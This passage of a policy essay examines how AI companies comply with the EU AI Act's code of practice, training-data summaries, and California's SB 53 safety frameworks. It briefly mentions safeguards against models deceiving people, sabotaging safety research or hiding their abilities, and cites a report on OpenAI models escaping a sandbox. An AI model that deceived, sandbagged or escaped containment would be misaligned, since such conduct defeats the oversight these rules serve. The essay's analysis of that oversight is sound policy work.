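According to the FAQ, providers that don't sign may receive more requests for information, and more requests for access so that the AI Office can evaluate their models, throughout each model's life. The FAQ's stated reason is that the AI Office knows less about how these providers comply and needs more detail, including about later changes to a model. After Meta's announcement, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that companies that don't sign "may be exposed to more regulatory scrutiny", according to Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice*. A company with a large legal department may accept the extra scrutiny. It would be a greater burden for a start-up, which may be one reason why small firms signed.

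xAI faces both regimes at once. Under the FAQ, a company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of signing for the duties which that chapter covers. The AI Office can check xAI's safety measures against its commitments, but xAI has to make its own case on documentation and copyright.

It is not yet clear whether signatories get easier treatment. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Signing does not exempt a company from questions and was never supposed to, and incidents would justify questioning any provider.

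The code also gives companies a convenient way to present their work. In July 2026, days before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). This is the company's own account and proves little about its practice, but outsiders can compare it with a public text, which they can't do with a general promise to be responsible.

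### The Signatory Taskforce

Signing also gives a company a say in what the code means. In early 2026 the AI Office announced a Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs and any signatory may join. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose AI* (Werner, 2026) reports that most signatories have joined. Members must meet at least once a year to discuss how to apply the commitments, comment on draft guidance and hear what the regulator expects. The AI Office publishes the list of members and short summaries of the meetings, leaving out commercially confidential material.

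In practice, the taskforce has met more often than that. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026. One topic was the clauses in some safety frameworks that let a company change its precautions if a competitor releases a highly capable and possibly unsafe model. The code's drafters left the rules on such clauses open to interpretation. The AI Office told members to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. The meeting also covered what signatories must publish about their crawlers, and how rights holders can be notified automatically when that information changes.

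Picciotto objects to neat scales of compliance because companies and officials work out what a rule means as they apply it, which describes the Taskforce well. This helps the regulator, which can correct a bad reading before a company builds a framework around it. It also carries a risk, because the supervised companies get regular chances to argue for the readings that suit them, while rights holders and safety researchers take part only if the Taskforce decides to consult them. The Taskforce does not replace the AI Office's formal public consultations, which are a partial safeguard.

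Meta refused to sign the code, so it has no seat in the discussions about what the code means in practice. If the AI Office uses the code to assess every company, it will compare Meta's measures with a text that Meta's competitors helped to interpret. This may be the largest disadvantage of refusing, but that will only become clear after years of decisions.

### Whether signatories disclose more

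If signing reflected a real commitment to openness, signatories' models should have better public documentation. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that researchers at Bundesdruckerei, the German state's printing company, built to help public bodies choose a language model. Its data bear on this question because one part of the benchmark scores transparency.

The team drew up 20 questions from the code's documentation form, on details such as a model's size, licence, training data and energy use, and added one on whether the provider had signed the code. For each of 39 models from 13 providers, two people independently searched the provider's website, the model's documentation and its technical papers. They gave each answer 0 points for no information, 1 for partial and 2 for clear, so the maximum was 42. The team also had an AI model score the answers, and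 a team member reviewed the 27% of cases in which its scores differed from the human ones.

The 18 models from signatories averaged 27.6 points and the other 21 averaged 26.3. Dalerci and colleagues call the difference marginal and attribute almost all of it to the "use and deployment" domain.

| Domain | Signatories' models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Distribution and access | 76.8% | 84.9% |
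| Architecture and properties | 93.5% | 100% |
| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Computing power and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |

Even this overstates the signatories' lead, because one question gives 2 points for signing, which every signatory's model receives and no other model can. Without that question, signatories average about 25.6 out of 40, slightly below the rest, which still average 26.3.

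The two groups do different kinds of business, which probably explains most of the pattern, so the pattern does not show that signing makes companies more secretive. All the signatories' models in the sample come from Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. These companies sell access to models over the internet and need published terms that tell customers what they may and may not do, which earns them points for use and deployment. The other group contains more research labs and small teams that release a model's weights for anyone to download. Publishing the weights almost inevitably reveals the architecture, and these developers must also explain how to get the model and under what licence. Each group would probably document its models much as it does now if the code did not exist.

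Signing was a poor predictor of individual models' scores. Swiss AI's Apertus 70B had the highest score, 38, although Swiss AI had not signed and so could get at most 40. Its developers had designed it with the AI Act in mind. Two of Meta's Llama 3.2 models and three of Google's Gemma models each scored 31, even though the Gemma scores included the 2 points for signing. A Mistral model modified by Nous Research had the lowest score, 18. Groups that modify other developers' models often describe their own changes but leave out what the original developer disclosed.

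The study is also weak evidence of what the code has changed. Several of the models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 2, came out in 2024, before the code existed, and the Act's duties don't apply to models that old until August 2027. More importantly, the study counted public information, while the transparency chapter mainly requires signatories to keep a form ready for the AI Office. A signatory could fill in every field and still score badly because it published none of it. A fairer test would compare what the same company disclosed about similar models before and after it signed, or compare the files that signatories and non-signatories give the AI Office, though only the AI Office could make the second comparison.

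### What happened to the code on disinformation

The closest precedent is the EU's code of practice on disinformation, which large online platforms joined voluntarily and which later gained legal force. Werner notes that the Signatory Taskforce is modelled on a permanent taskforce under that code. The disinformation code's history is a warning about how signatories may respond when voluntary commitments become binding.

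Twitter left the EU's code of practice on disinformation in May 2023, about three months before the main duties of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, began to apply to it. Other platforms stayed but withdrew some of their commitments before the text became a code of conduct under the DSA in July 2025. Google, for example, dropped its commitments on fact-checking. The DSA's audit rules may explain the timing. Independent auditors must check each year whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they have made under codes of conduct. Platforms had previously been able to make and break these commitments with few consequences, and by withdrawing them in time they could avoid the audits.

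One important similarity between the disinformation code and the AI code is that a company can withdraw from either while the underlying law continues to bind it, so it can wait to see how strict enforcement is before deciding. The comparison is weaker in other respects. Platforms could choose individual commitments from the disinformation code, which made it easy to drop one without attracting much notice. An AI provider can only sign or leave a whole chapter, and the Commission's page shows which chapters each provider has signed. The platforms also made their promises years before the disinformation code gained legal force, whereas AI companies signed knowing that the duties would begin within days and enforcement a year later. If AI companies had planned to leave when the code began to matter, August 2026 was a natural moment, but the large signatories were still on the list the following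 month.

How much an AI company would gain by leaving also depends on the chapter. A provider that left the copyright chapter would still need a copyright policy, while one that left the safety and security chapter would have only broad duties to assess risks and protect its model adequately. These resemble the DSA's general duty on large platforms to reduce systemic risks, which leaves much unspecified once a platform drops a specific commitment. If signatories start to leave, the public would probably lose most from departures from the safety and security chapter.

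The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, and when it updates the text, it will invite signatories to sign the new version. A company that regrets signing can then decline to sign again, without having to withdraw publicly as Twitter did.

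## Training-data summaries: disclosing late, little or not at all

Signing the EU code is optional, but every provider must publish a training-data summary. The summary follows a standard form, so anyone can compare a company's answers with the questions. The summaries are therefore a good test of how little a company can disclose without breaching the rules.

### The template

The European Commission published its template for training-data summaries on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish them began. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary should help people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. It must cover all stages of training. Providers must publish it by the day they release the model in the EU, on their own website and wherever else they offer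 the model to the public.

| Part of the template | What the provider must state | What it may leave vague or omit |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and model | Contact details, models covered, release date, any existing model it modified | Nothing |
| Type and size of data | Whether the data includes text, images, audio or video; a size band for each; languages; latest collection date | Exact sizes |
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large dataset (over 3% of the public data of its type) | Smaller datasets, which need only a general description |
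| Licensed data | Whether it has licensing deals, and for what types of data | The licensors' names |
| Other private datasets | Names, if already publicly known | All other names |
| Scraped data | Crawlers' names and behaviour, collection period, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and individual works |
| User data | Whether it trained on users' data, and from which products | The amount |
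| Synthetic data | Which AI models on the market generated it | Names of unreleased models |
| Other sources | A description | Names and amounts |
| Data processing | How it respects rights holders' refusals and removes illegal content | Details of its internal practices |

The size bands are so wide that a model trained on 11 trillion tokens of text (words or parts of words) falls into the same band as one trained on 100 trillion. Providers don't have to disclose the mix either, so a reader can't tell whether licensed newspapers supplied half the text or a tiny fraction of it. Open Future, a think tank that had drafted its own blueprint for the template, wanted precise figures. It complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office had weakened the template's substance.

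For rights holders, the list of domain names is probably the most useful field. A newspaper that finds its own domain there knows that the company trained on its pages. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a domain isn't listed, the Commission recommends, but does not require, that the provider tell rights holders on request whether it used the site.

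### The first five summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, built a method for grading these summaries. They split the template into separate pieces of information and wrote 242 checks. The field for the provider's name and contact details, for example, became two checks. A summary earned 1 point, half a point or none on each check, weighted by importance. Checks of clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness produced a transparency score, while checks of accessibility and comprehension produced a usefulness score. They skipped questions that didn't apply to a model but counted optional fields, to reward providers that went beyond the minimum.

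A search in January 2026 found no training-data summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It found four from smaller developers, and a document from Microsoft with a similar structure.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
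| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The Apertus team filled in every field and marked the ones that did not apply. Microsoft left out whole sections and most of the one on user data. When asked whether it had trained on public data, it wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

Microsoft's failing grade does not prove a breach. The company never labelled the file as its AI Act summary, and it released Phi-4 in December 2024, so the summary isn't due until August 2027. The high grades also need careful interpretation. Bria trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little, and Apertus's developers ran no crawler of their own, according to Maynard, a commentator who compares the summaries online. Google has more fields to fill in and more to lose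 by disclosing. Still, the grades show that a small team can complete the form.

### Who has published since

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the large companies that had still not published a summary using the template in March 2026, seven months after the duty began.

Companies published their summaries as enforcement approached. Before xAI filed in July, Maynard had counted summaries for eleven models from seven providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a count made five days after enforcement began by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, shows that Anthropic and Mistral had published summaries too. By early December the lab's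 running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary in August, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since published theirs.

Some companies now publish on time. xAI dated its summary for Grok 4.5 six days before the model's release, and OpenAI dated its summary for GPT-6 Astra one day before.

The tracker also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which the Lab found none. Google has 14 of them and Anthropic six. The Lab calls this list preliminary, and it probably includes some models that don't belong. One is Palmyra X5, which was already WRITER's flagship in May 2025 and so doesn't need a summary until August 2027. Other models may share a summary with a related model, which the Commission allows if the contents would be identical. OpenAI, for instance, published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently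 not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The timing suggests that companies were waiting until they could face consequences for not disclosing, though it is also consistent with slow preparation. Blankvoort and colleagues note that Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv in January 2026 that they were still working out what the rules required. Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative had already done so, which makes that explanation less convincing.

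### What the large providers left out

The Lab mostly gives the large commercial providers' summaries a C or C+ for transparency and between a C and a D+ for usefulness. Refusing the EU code made little difference to the grades. Meta refused it, and its summaries got a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, the same as most summaries from Anthropic, which signed it.

In its August review, the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had listed the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, without identifying the version, so readers cannot look up which pages it contained. Mistral did not name its crawler, which makes it harder for website owners to block it. Many of the summaries were hard to find, although the Commission wants them to be clearly visible. OpenAI, for example, put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act.

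OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives some substantive details about the training data. The company trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a million hours of video. The data, some collected as late as August 2026, also included output from OpenAI's earlier models and, subject to users' settings, conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex.

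Other answers give much less detail. In the field for domain names, OpenAI described kinds of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". It added a third box, "Other", to the template's yes-or-no question about licensing deals with rights holders, ticked it, and wrote about "broad partnerships". It also named GPTBot as its only crawler and gave a collection period starting around March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. Someone else presumably collected the oldest pages, but the summary does not identify that collector.

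xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) has almost the same list of site types, in almost the same order. In both documents, the company "partnered with third parties to access data spanning a diverse set of domains". xAI didn't name a single dataset. Either one company borrowed from the other, or both worked from a common draft. OpenAI had already filed for an earlier model, so xAI may have treated that filing as the going rate.

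The start of enforcement had not changed this by September. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some of the AI Office's first requests for information, sent on 24 August, concerned copyright. OpenAI published its summary for GPT-6 Astra nine days later, still without a list of domains.

### The possible defences

The duty to publish a summary was already binding before August 2026, although the Commission could not yet enforce it. The lack of enforcement explains why nobody fined a company that published nothing, but short notice is a better excuse. OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks after the template came out, so a late summary would have been understandable, but a delay of many months is much harder to excuse.

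The exemption for older models is a sound defence for models released before 2 August 2025. A company might stretch it by arguing that a new release is only a version of an old model. Under the Commission's notice, the summary for such a version needs to cover only the added training data and link to the original model's summary. If the original predates August 2025, that summary may not exist until August 2027, and most of the data could stay undisclosed until then. Blankvoort and colleagues weren't sure how to apply the law to SmolLM3, which Hugging Face had built on an earlier model. The Commission was at one point still assessing whether newer models fell under the duty immediately, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. OpenAI can't argue that GPT-6 Astra is a version of an older model, because its own summary describes the model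 as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of a prior one.

Article 53 requires a summary of training data "according to a template", so a paragraph in a model card, the document that describes a new model, is not enough, though some companies may have hoped it would be. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduces what OpenAI, Google and Mistral wrote about training data for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large 3. OpenAI's text is a single sentence that mentions public information from the internet, data from partners and material from users and trainers. None of the three passages gives a size band or names a dataset or a crawler.

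The phrase "sufficiently detailed" is vague on its own, but the Commission wrote the template to settle how much detail is sufficient. Providers can therefore cite the phrase's vagueness in their defence only where the template is also vague. For example, a provider asked for a "general description" of its private datasets can defend a very general one.

The domain list is the hard case, partly because of the Commission's drafting. Its notice twice describes the list as being in "summarised narrative form", which a company's lawyers could quote in its defence. But the instructions in the field require a list of domain names, give "example.com" as an illustration and suggest a downloadable file. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the 10% rule. A company unsure of the scope might in good faith list too few domains,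 but that uncertainty would not explain listing none.

| Conduct | Best description | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No summary for a model released after 2 August 2025 | Plain breach | The duty began a year before enforcement |
| A paragraph in a model card | Plain breach | The Act requires the template |
| Wide size bands and general descriptions of private data | Minimal compliance | The template allows both |
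| A summary on a page that few people will find | Creative compliance | The document exists, but rights holders can't easily use it |
| Treating a new model as a version of an old one to postpone most of the disclosure | Creative compliance, if the model really is a version | The company uses a transitional rule to keep most of the data undisclosed |
| Kinds of website in place of domain names | Creative compliance at best, probably a breach | One phrase in the notice supports it, but the field's instructions contradict it |

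A single summary can fall into several categories. OpenAI's summary minimally complies with the requirements on size and private data, but probably breaches the requirement on domains.

### The wider decline in transparency

AI companies were already disclosing less before the thin summaries appeared. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point, covering the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time.

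The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Changes in method explain part of the fall. Only nine indicators stayed the same, many of the others became stricter, and fewer companies prepared their own reports, which tend to score higher because they can include unpublished information. But of the nine companies that were also scored in 2024, seven lost points, and some stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. Mistral fell from 55 to 18 and Meta from 60 to 31.

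Training data was among the weakest areas. Companies earned 15% of the available points on the size, languages and subject matter of their data, and on outsiders' access to it. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage openness, but they found that companies under similar pressure behaved very differently. IBM earned every point on training data and scored 95 overall, the highest in the index's history.

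IBM's case shows that a missing summary is not enough to infer a company's motives. The AI Accountability Lab lists four recent IBM models without a summary and has found none from the company. IBM had already told researchers so much about its data that it could have filled in the template easily. Perhaps nobody at IBM wrote the summaries, or they exist and the Lab could not find them.

Wan and colleagues concluded that the EU code had not yet affected how much companies disclose, since it appeared halfway through their work. Signatories, including xAI, scored 11.2 points higher on average than the other companies, but without IBM the gap shrinks to about four. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, also helped write the code, though the finding is hardly favorable to it. The researchers expected the training-data summaries to raise scores in 2026 and aligned their indicators with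 the template to measure the effect. The 2025 edition still seems to be the latest, so nobody has yet tested that prediction.

### The filings in California

California's AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" of training data covering twelve categories, such as how the developer acquired the data and whether it contains copyrighted material (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). The state provides no template like the EU's.

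OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first to file. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes their filings as general and close to the statute's wording. OpenAI listed public internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data, human-labelled data and user data. Orr points out that a copyright holder can't tell from this list whether OpenAI used a particular work. xAI sued over the act, lost an initial ruling in March 2026 and is appealing.

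As of January 2026, OpenAI had published a training-data summary under California's AB 2013 but not under the EU rules, which had taken effect five months earlier. This may be because the Californian summary took little work to write and revealed little. AB 2013 asks for a "high-level" summary, which a list of broad categories arguably satisfies, whereas a summary that vague can breach the EU rules. Fear of punishment doesn't obviously explain the difference, because AB 2013 names no enforcer and the Commission could not yet enforce the EU duty.

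The template also seems to have led OpenAI to disclose more than California's open-ended wording did. OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra includes size bands, a crawler's name and collection dates, because the form has a box for each. Gaps are also easier to see, since a reader can tell that something is missing when a box meant for websites lists none.

### Whether a complete summary would help

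Orr objects to the whole approach of listing contents, because a list shows what went into a model but not why the developer chose it or how anyone might contest the choice. Developers have not explained, for example, how their crawlers discover pages or decide which to collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Orr also argues that documentation written afterwards makes improvised decisions look more orderly than they were, and that more detailed lists would not fix this.

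The objection is persuasive for research on bias. A researcher who wants to know why a model handles Estonian badly would learn more from the filtering rules than from half a million domain names. The objection is weaker for copyright, because a publisher first needs to know whether the company took its pages, and a list of domains can show that. The template's limits are a bigger problem for a small publisher, whose site may be among the 90% of domains that the provider never has to list.

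Open Future expects few surprises for a different reason. It thinks the large developers all train on essentially the same public web, so their domain lists would be nearly identical and reveal no meaningful trade secrets. It still wants the lists published, because proof that every major model depends on the same material could shift the debate from individual copyright claims towards paying for the public information sources they all use.

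If the lists really are so predictable, publishing them should give competitors little advantage. It could hurt the companies much more in court, because a rights holder who now only suspects that a company used its site would have the company's written admission.

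## Safety frameworks that companies write for themselves

Lawmakers have let AI companies decide many of the questions they answer about severe risks, as well as the answers. Under California's SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety framework and must then follow it. For training data, by contrast, the Commission set the questions, and the large companies answered them in little detail.

### The company's own text as the rule

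If a developer doesn't follow its framework, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Because the statute sets no thresholds of its own, two developers could release equally risky models after identical tests, and only the one that had promised more in its framework would break the law.

An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than the vetoed SB 1047. There is a serious case for this design because, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains, lawmakers may entrench policies that don't work if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore relies on the companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies are supposed to verify what the companies claim.

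Verification is the weaker part of the arrangement. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

The EU code sets external criteria for a company's safety framework, such as a requirement to define tiers of risk. The company still decides where each tier begins, so in the EU, as in California, it chooses how much risk is acceptable. But the AI Office can object to the framework itself. A signatory whose framework is far too vague may therefore breach its commitments as soon as it submits it. In California, a developer that says something about all ten required topics has probably met its duty to publish a framework.

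### Why a lawyer would remove the numbers

A promise to act "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a specific one. While frameworks were voluntary, breaking a promise brought a company some bad press. Once the law attaches a penalty, a company can lose a case over any number in its framework, and companies get no credit under SB 53 for promising more than the minimum. A cautious legal department will therefore remove the numbers.

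This can happen without bad faith. The company's engineers may keep running the same tests under an internal document that the lawyers never edited, but the public and the Attorney General can no longer check whether they do.

An invented example shows how much depends on the wording. Suppose a framework contains this commitment:

> Before we release a model, outside biologists will test it for at least 200 hours. If it raises beginners' scores on our laboratory-planning test by more than 20 percentage points, we will not release it until a new test shows a smaller rise.

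The legal department replaces it with this one:

> Before we release a model, we will do appropriate biological testing, with outside input where useful. We may delay release if we judge the risk unacceptable.

The company then gives outside biologists 60 hours with its next model, and they measure a rise of 26 points. The company adds a filter that blocks some questions about biology and releases the model without testing it again.

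| What the company did | What the state must prove under the precise text | What the state must prove under the vague text |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for 60 hours | That the biologists billed for fewer than 200 hours | That 60 hours was not "appropriate", probably through expert witnesses |
| Found a rise of 26 points | That the test report gives a figure above 20 | Nothing it could use, since the text sets no limit |
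| Released the model without a new test | That the release came before any second test | Nothing it could use, since "may delay" never requires a delay |

Under the precise text, the Attorney General's lawyers need an invoice, a test report and a release date, but no opinion about biology. They have only one arguable claim under the vague text, about the hours, and the company can call its own experts.

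A vague safety framework does not fully protect the company that wrote it. If the company announced that it had judged a risk acceptable, but an internal email showed that its managers believed the opposite, the state could allege that it had made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 also forbids. But somebody would have to find the email, which is one reason some people propose that regulators demand a list of a company's judgement calls.

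Precise commitments can also reduce safety. The 20-point limit might turn out to be based on the wrong measure, and a company committed to a poor test could keep running it after researchers had devised a better one. SB 53 addresses this by letting developers change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Companies have less excuse for vague commitments if they can openly revise a threshold they think is out of date, but they can also remove a precise commitment as easily as they can improve it.

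### What the frameworks promise

The best evidence on wording comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded reasons and supporting quotations for each company's score on each criterion.

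Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, for example with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as who decides and who audits | 20% | 75% |

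The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. SaferAI helped devise the benchmark, and aviation has had decades to develop its methods. The researchers also scored whether a framework contained a commitment, without judging its quality or whether the company kept it. A company with careful staff and a badly written framework would score poorly.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. They often promised to develop safeguards without specifying them, especially for the risk of losing control of a model. The vague text in the example has these same features. Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept a commitment.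 They added that what counts as violating a framework under SB 53 remains legally unclear.

None of this shows that SB 53 made the companies' frameworks vague. The study appeared in December 2025, before the law took effect, and the companies had written their frameworks after a voluntary pledge at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They must have had other reasons for loose wording, such as uncertainty about the technology or a wish to keep their options open. The argument about legal departments is a prediction that companies which were already vague will have little reason to become more precise now that precise commitments can lead to penalties.

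The natural test would be to score the frameworks that companies have published under SB 53 in the same way and compare the results, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. There are enough documents for one. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025 alone.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as adversarial testing, public reporting and the protection of model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that it was still unclear from the wording what a company had to do to meet them. They therefore split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024.

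The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of them scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company that received one may still have protected its weights. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, some may have kept quiet for security reasons, and some of the 16 mostly don't develop models. Still, more than two years after the first companies signed, outsiders could not tell whether most of the companies had kept their promise to protect their weights. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments state both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. SB 53 improves on the commitments by requiring large developers to write about the security of their weights, but it lets them decide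 what evidence, if any, to promise.

### What keeps some precision in

If legal risk were the only influence, every framework would consist of phrases like "as appropriate". Several pressures work against that, with varying force.

A framework that omitted one of the ten topics in California's SB 53 would breach the law on its face, but a developer can cover a topic in a sentence that commits it to very little. New York's requirement for detail should make this harder once it takes effect. The EU code may also help, because a company that gives the AI Office measurable tiers of risk has already done the difficult work and would look evasive if it published a much looser framework in California.

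Business customers have reason to want specific promises from AI companies, because a company that builds a product on a model may inherit some of the model's risks. But they may not read safety frameworks before buying. A bank, for example, can put its requirements in a contract instead, which would protect only the bank.

Staff are probably a stronger influence, because a clear threshold helps safety employees resist colleagues who want to release a model. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about violations of the act or substantial dangers to public safety. In September 2026, Mission Local reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development, and that an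 Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over safety. A vague framework makes it harder for employees who are willing to speak out to point to a violation, though they can still report a danger.

Comparison with rivals can raise or lower a company's safety standards. When one company publishes a detailed threshold, it is harder for the others to claim that doing so is impossible, and the peer ceiling of 54% counts only practices that at least one company already follows. But Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risks relative to those of competitors. If each company promises only to be no worse than the rest, they can all lower their standards together without breaking their promises.

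### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic also cited competition when it made the best-known change to a framework so far. It had promised to hold back a model if its safeguards were not ready, whatever other companies did, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

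The argument has some force, because a company that pauses alone does little about a risk that several companies are creating, and it may lose its influence over the others. But every leading developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will pause. The argument also leaves out a benefit of the old promise, which gave outsiders something definite to hold Anthropic to.

Anthropic made the change less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing fits the prediction about legal departments, because a promise to pause becomes dangerous to a company once a state can enforce it. But the timing is not evidence that the law caused the change. Anthropic's stated reason concerned competitors, and Stelling and colleagues had already found companies weakening their commitments before SB 53 applied to anyone.

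The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The four companies compete with each other and have the same regulator, so this finding can't be used to separate the effect of the law from the effect of competition.

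Dropping the promise has the same legal effect whatever Anthropic's motive. If the promise had stayed in its framework, the Attorney General could have sued the company for releasing a model it had promised to hold back. Without the promise, the same release is not a violation. SB 53 requires a company to justify such a change publicly, but it doesn't let the state reject the justification. The requirement does address a complaint by Stelling and colleagues that outsiders couldn't distinguish sensible updates from retreats.

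### Alleged breaches

The first public allegation that a company had broken its safety framework under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework required extra safeguards for models with that rating, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

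OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex had clarified it. On that reading, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxy tests.

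Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also argued that an earlier, weaker model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

To win such a case, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the framework required the safeguards because of the cybersecurity rating alone. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading instead, the state would have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, despite the company's own tests and with no agreed way to measure it. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. It would make sense to treat a safety framework similarly, since otherwise a company benefits from its own bad drafting, but no court seems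 to have decided whether the principle applies to these frameworks.

The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI's framework was fairly specific. If the framework had promised just "appropriate safeguards for higher-risk models", outsiders would have had no clear commitment to compare with the release. Other companies' lawyers have presumably noticed that vague wording reduces the risk of such complaints.

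The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

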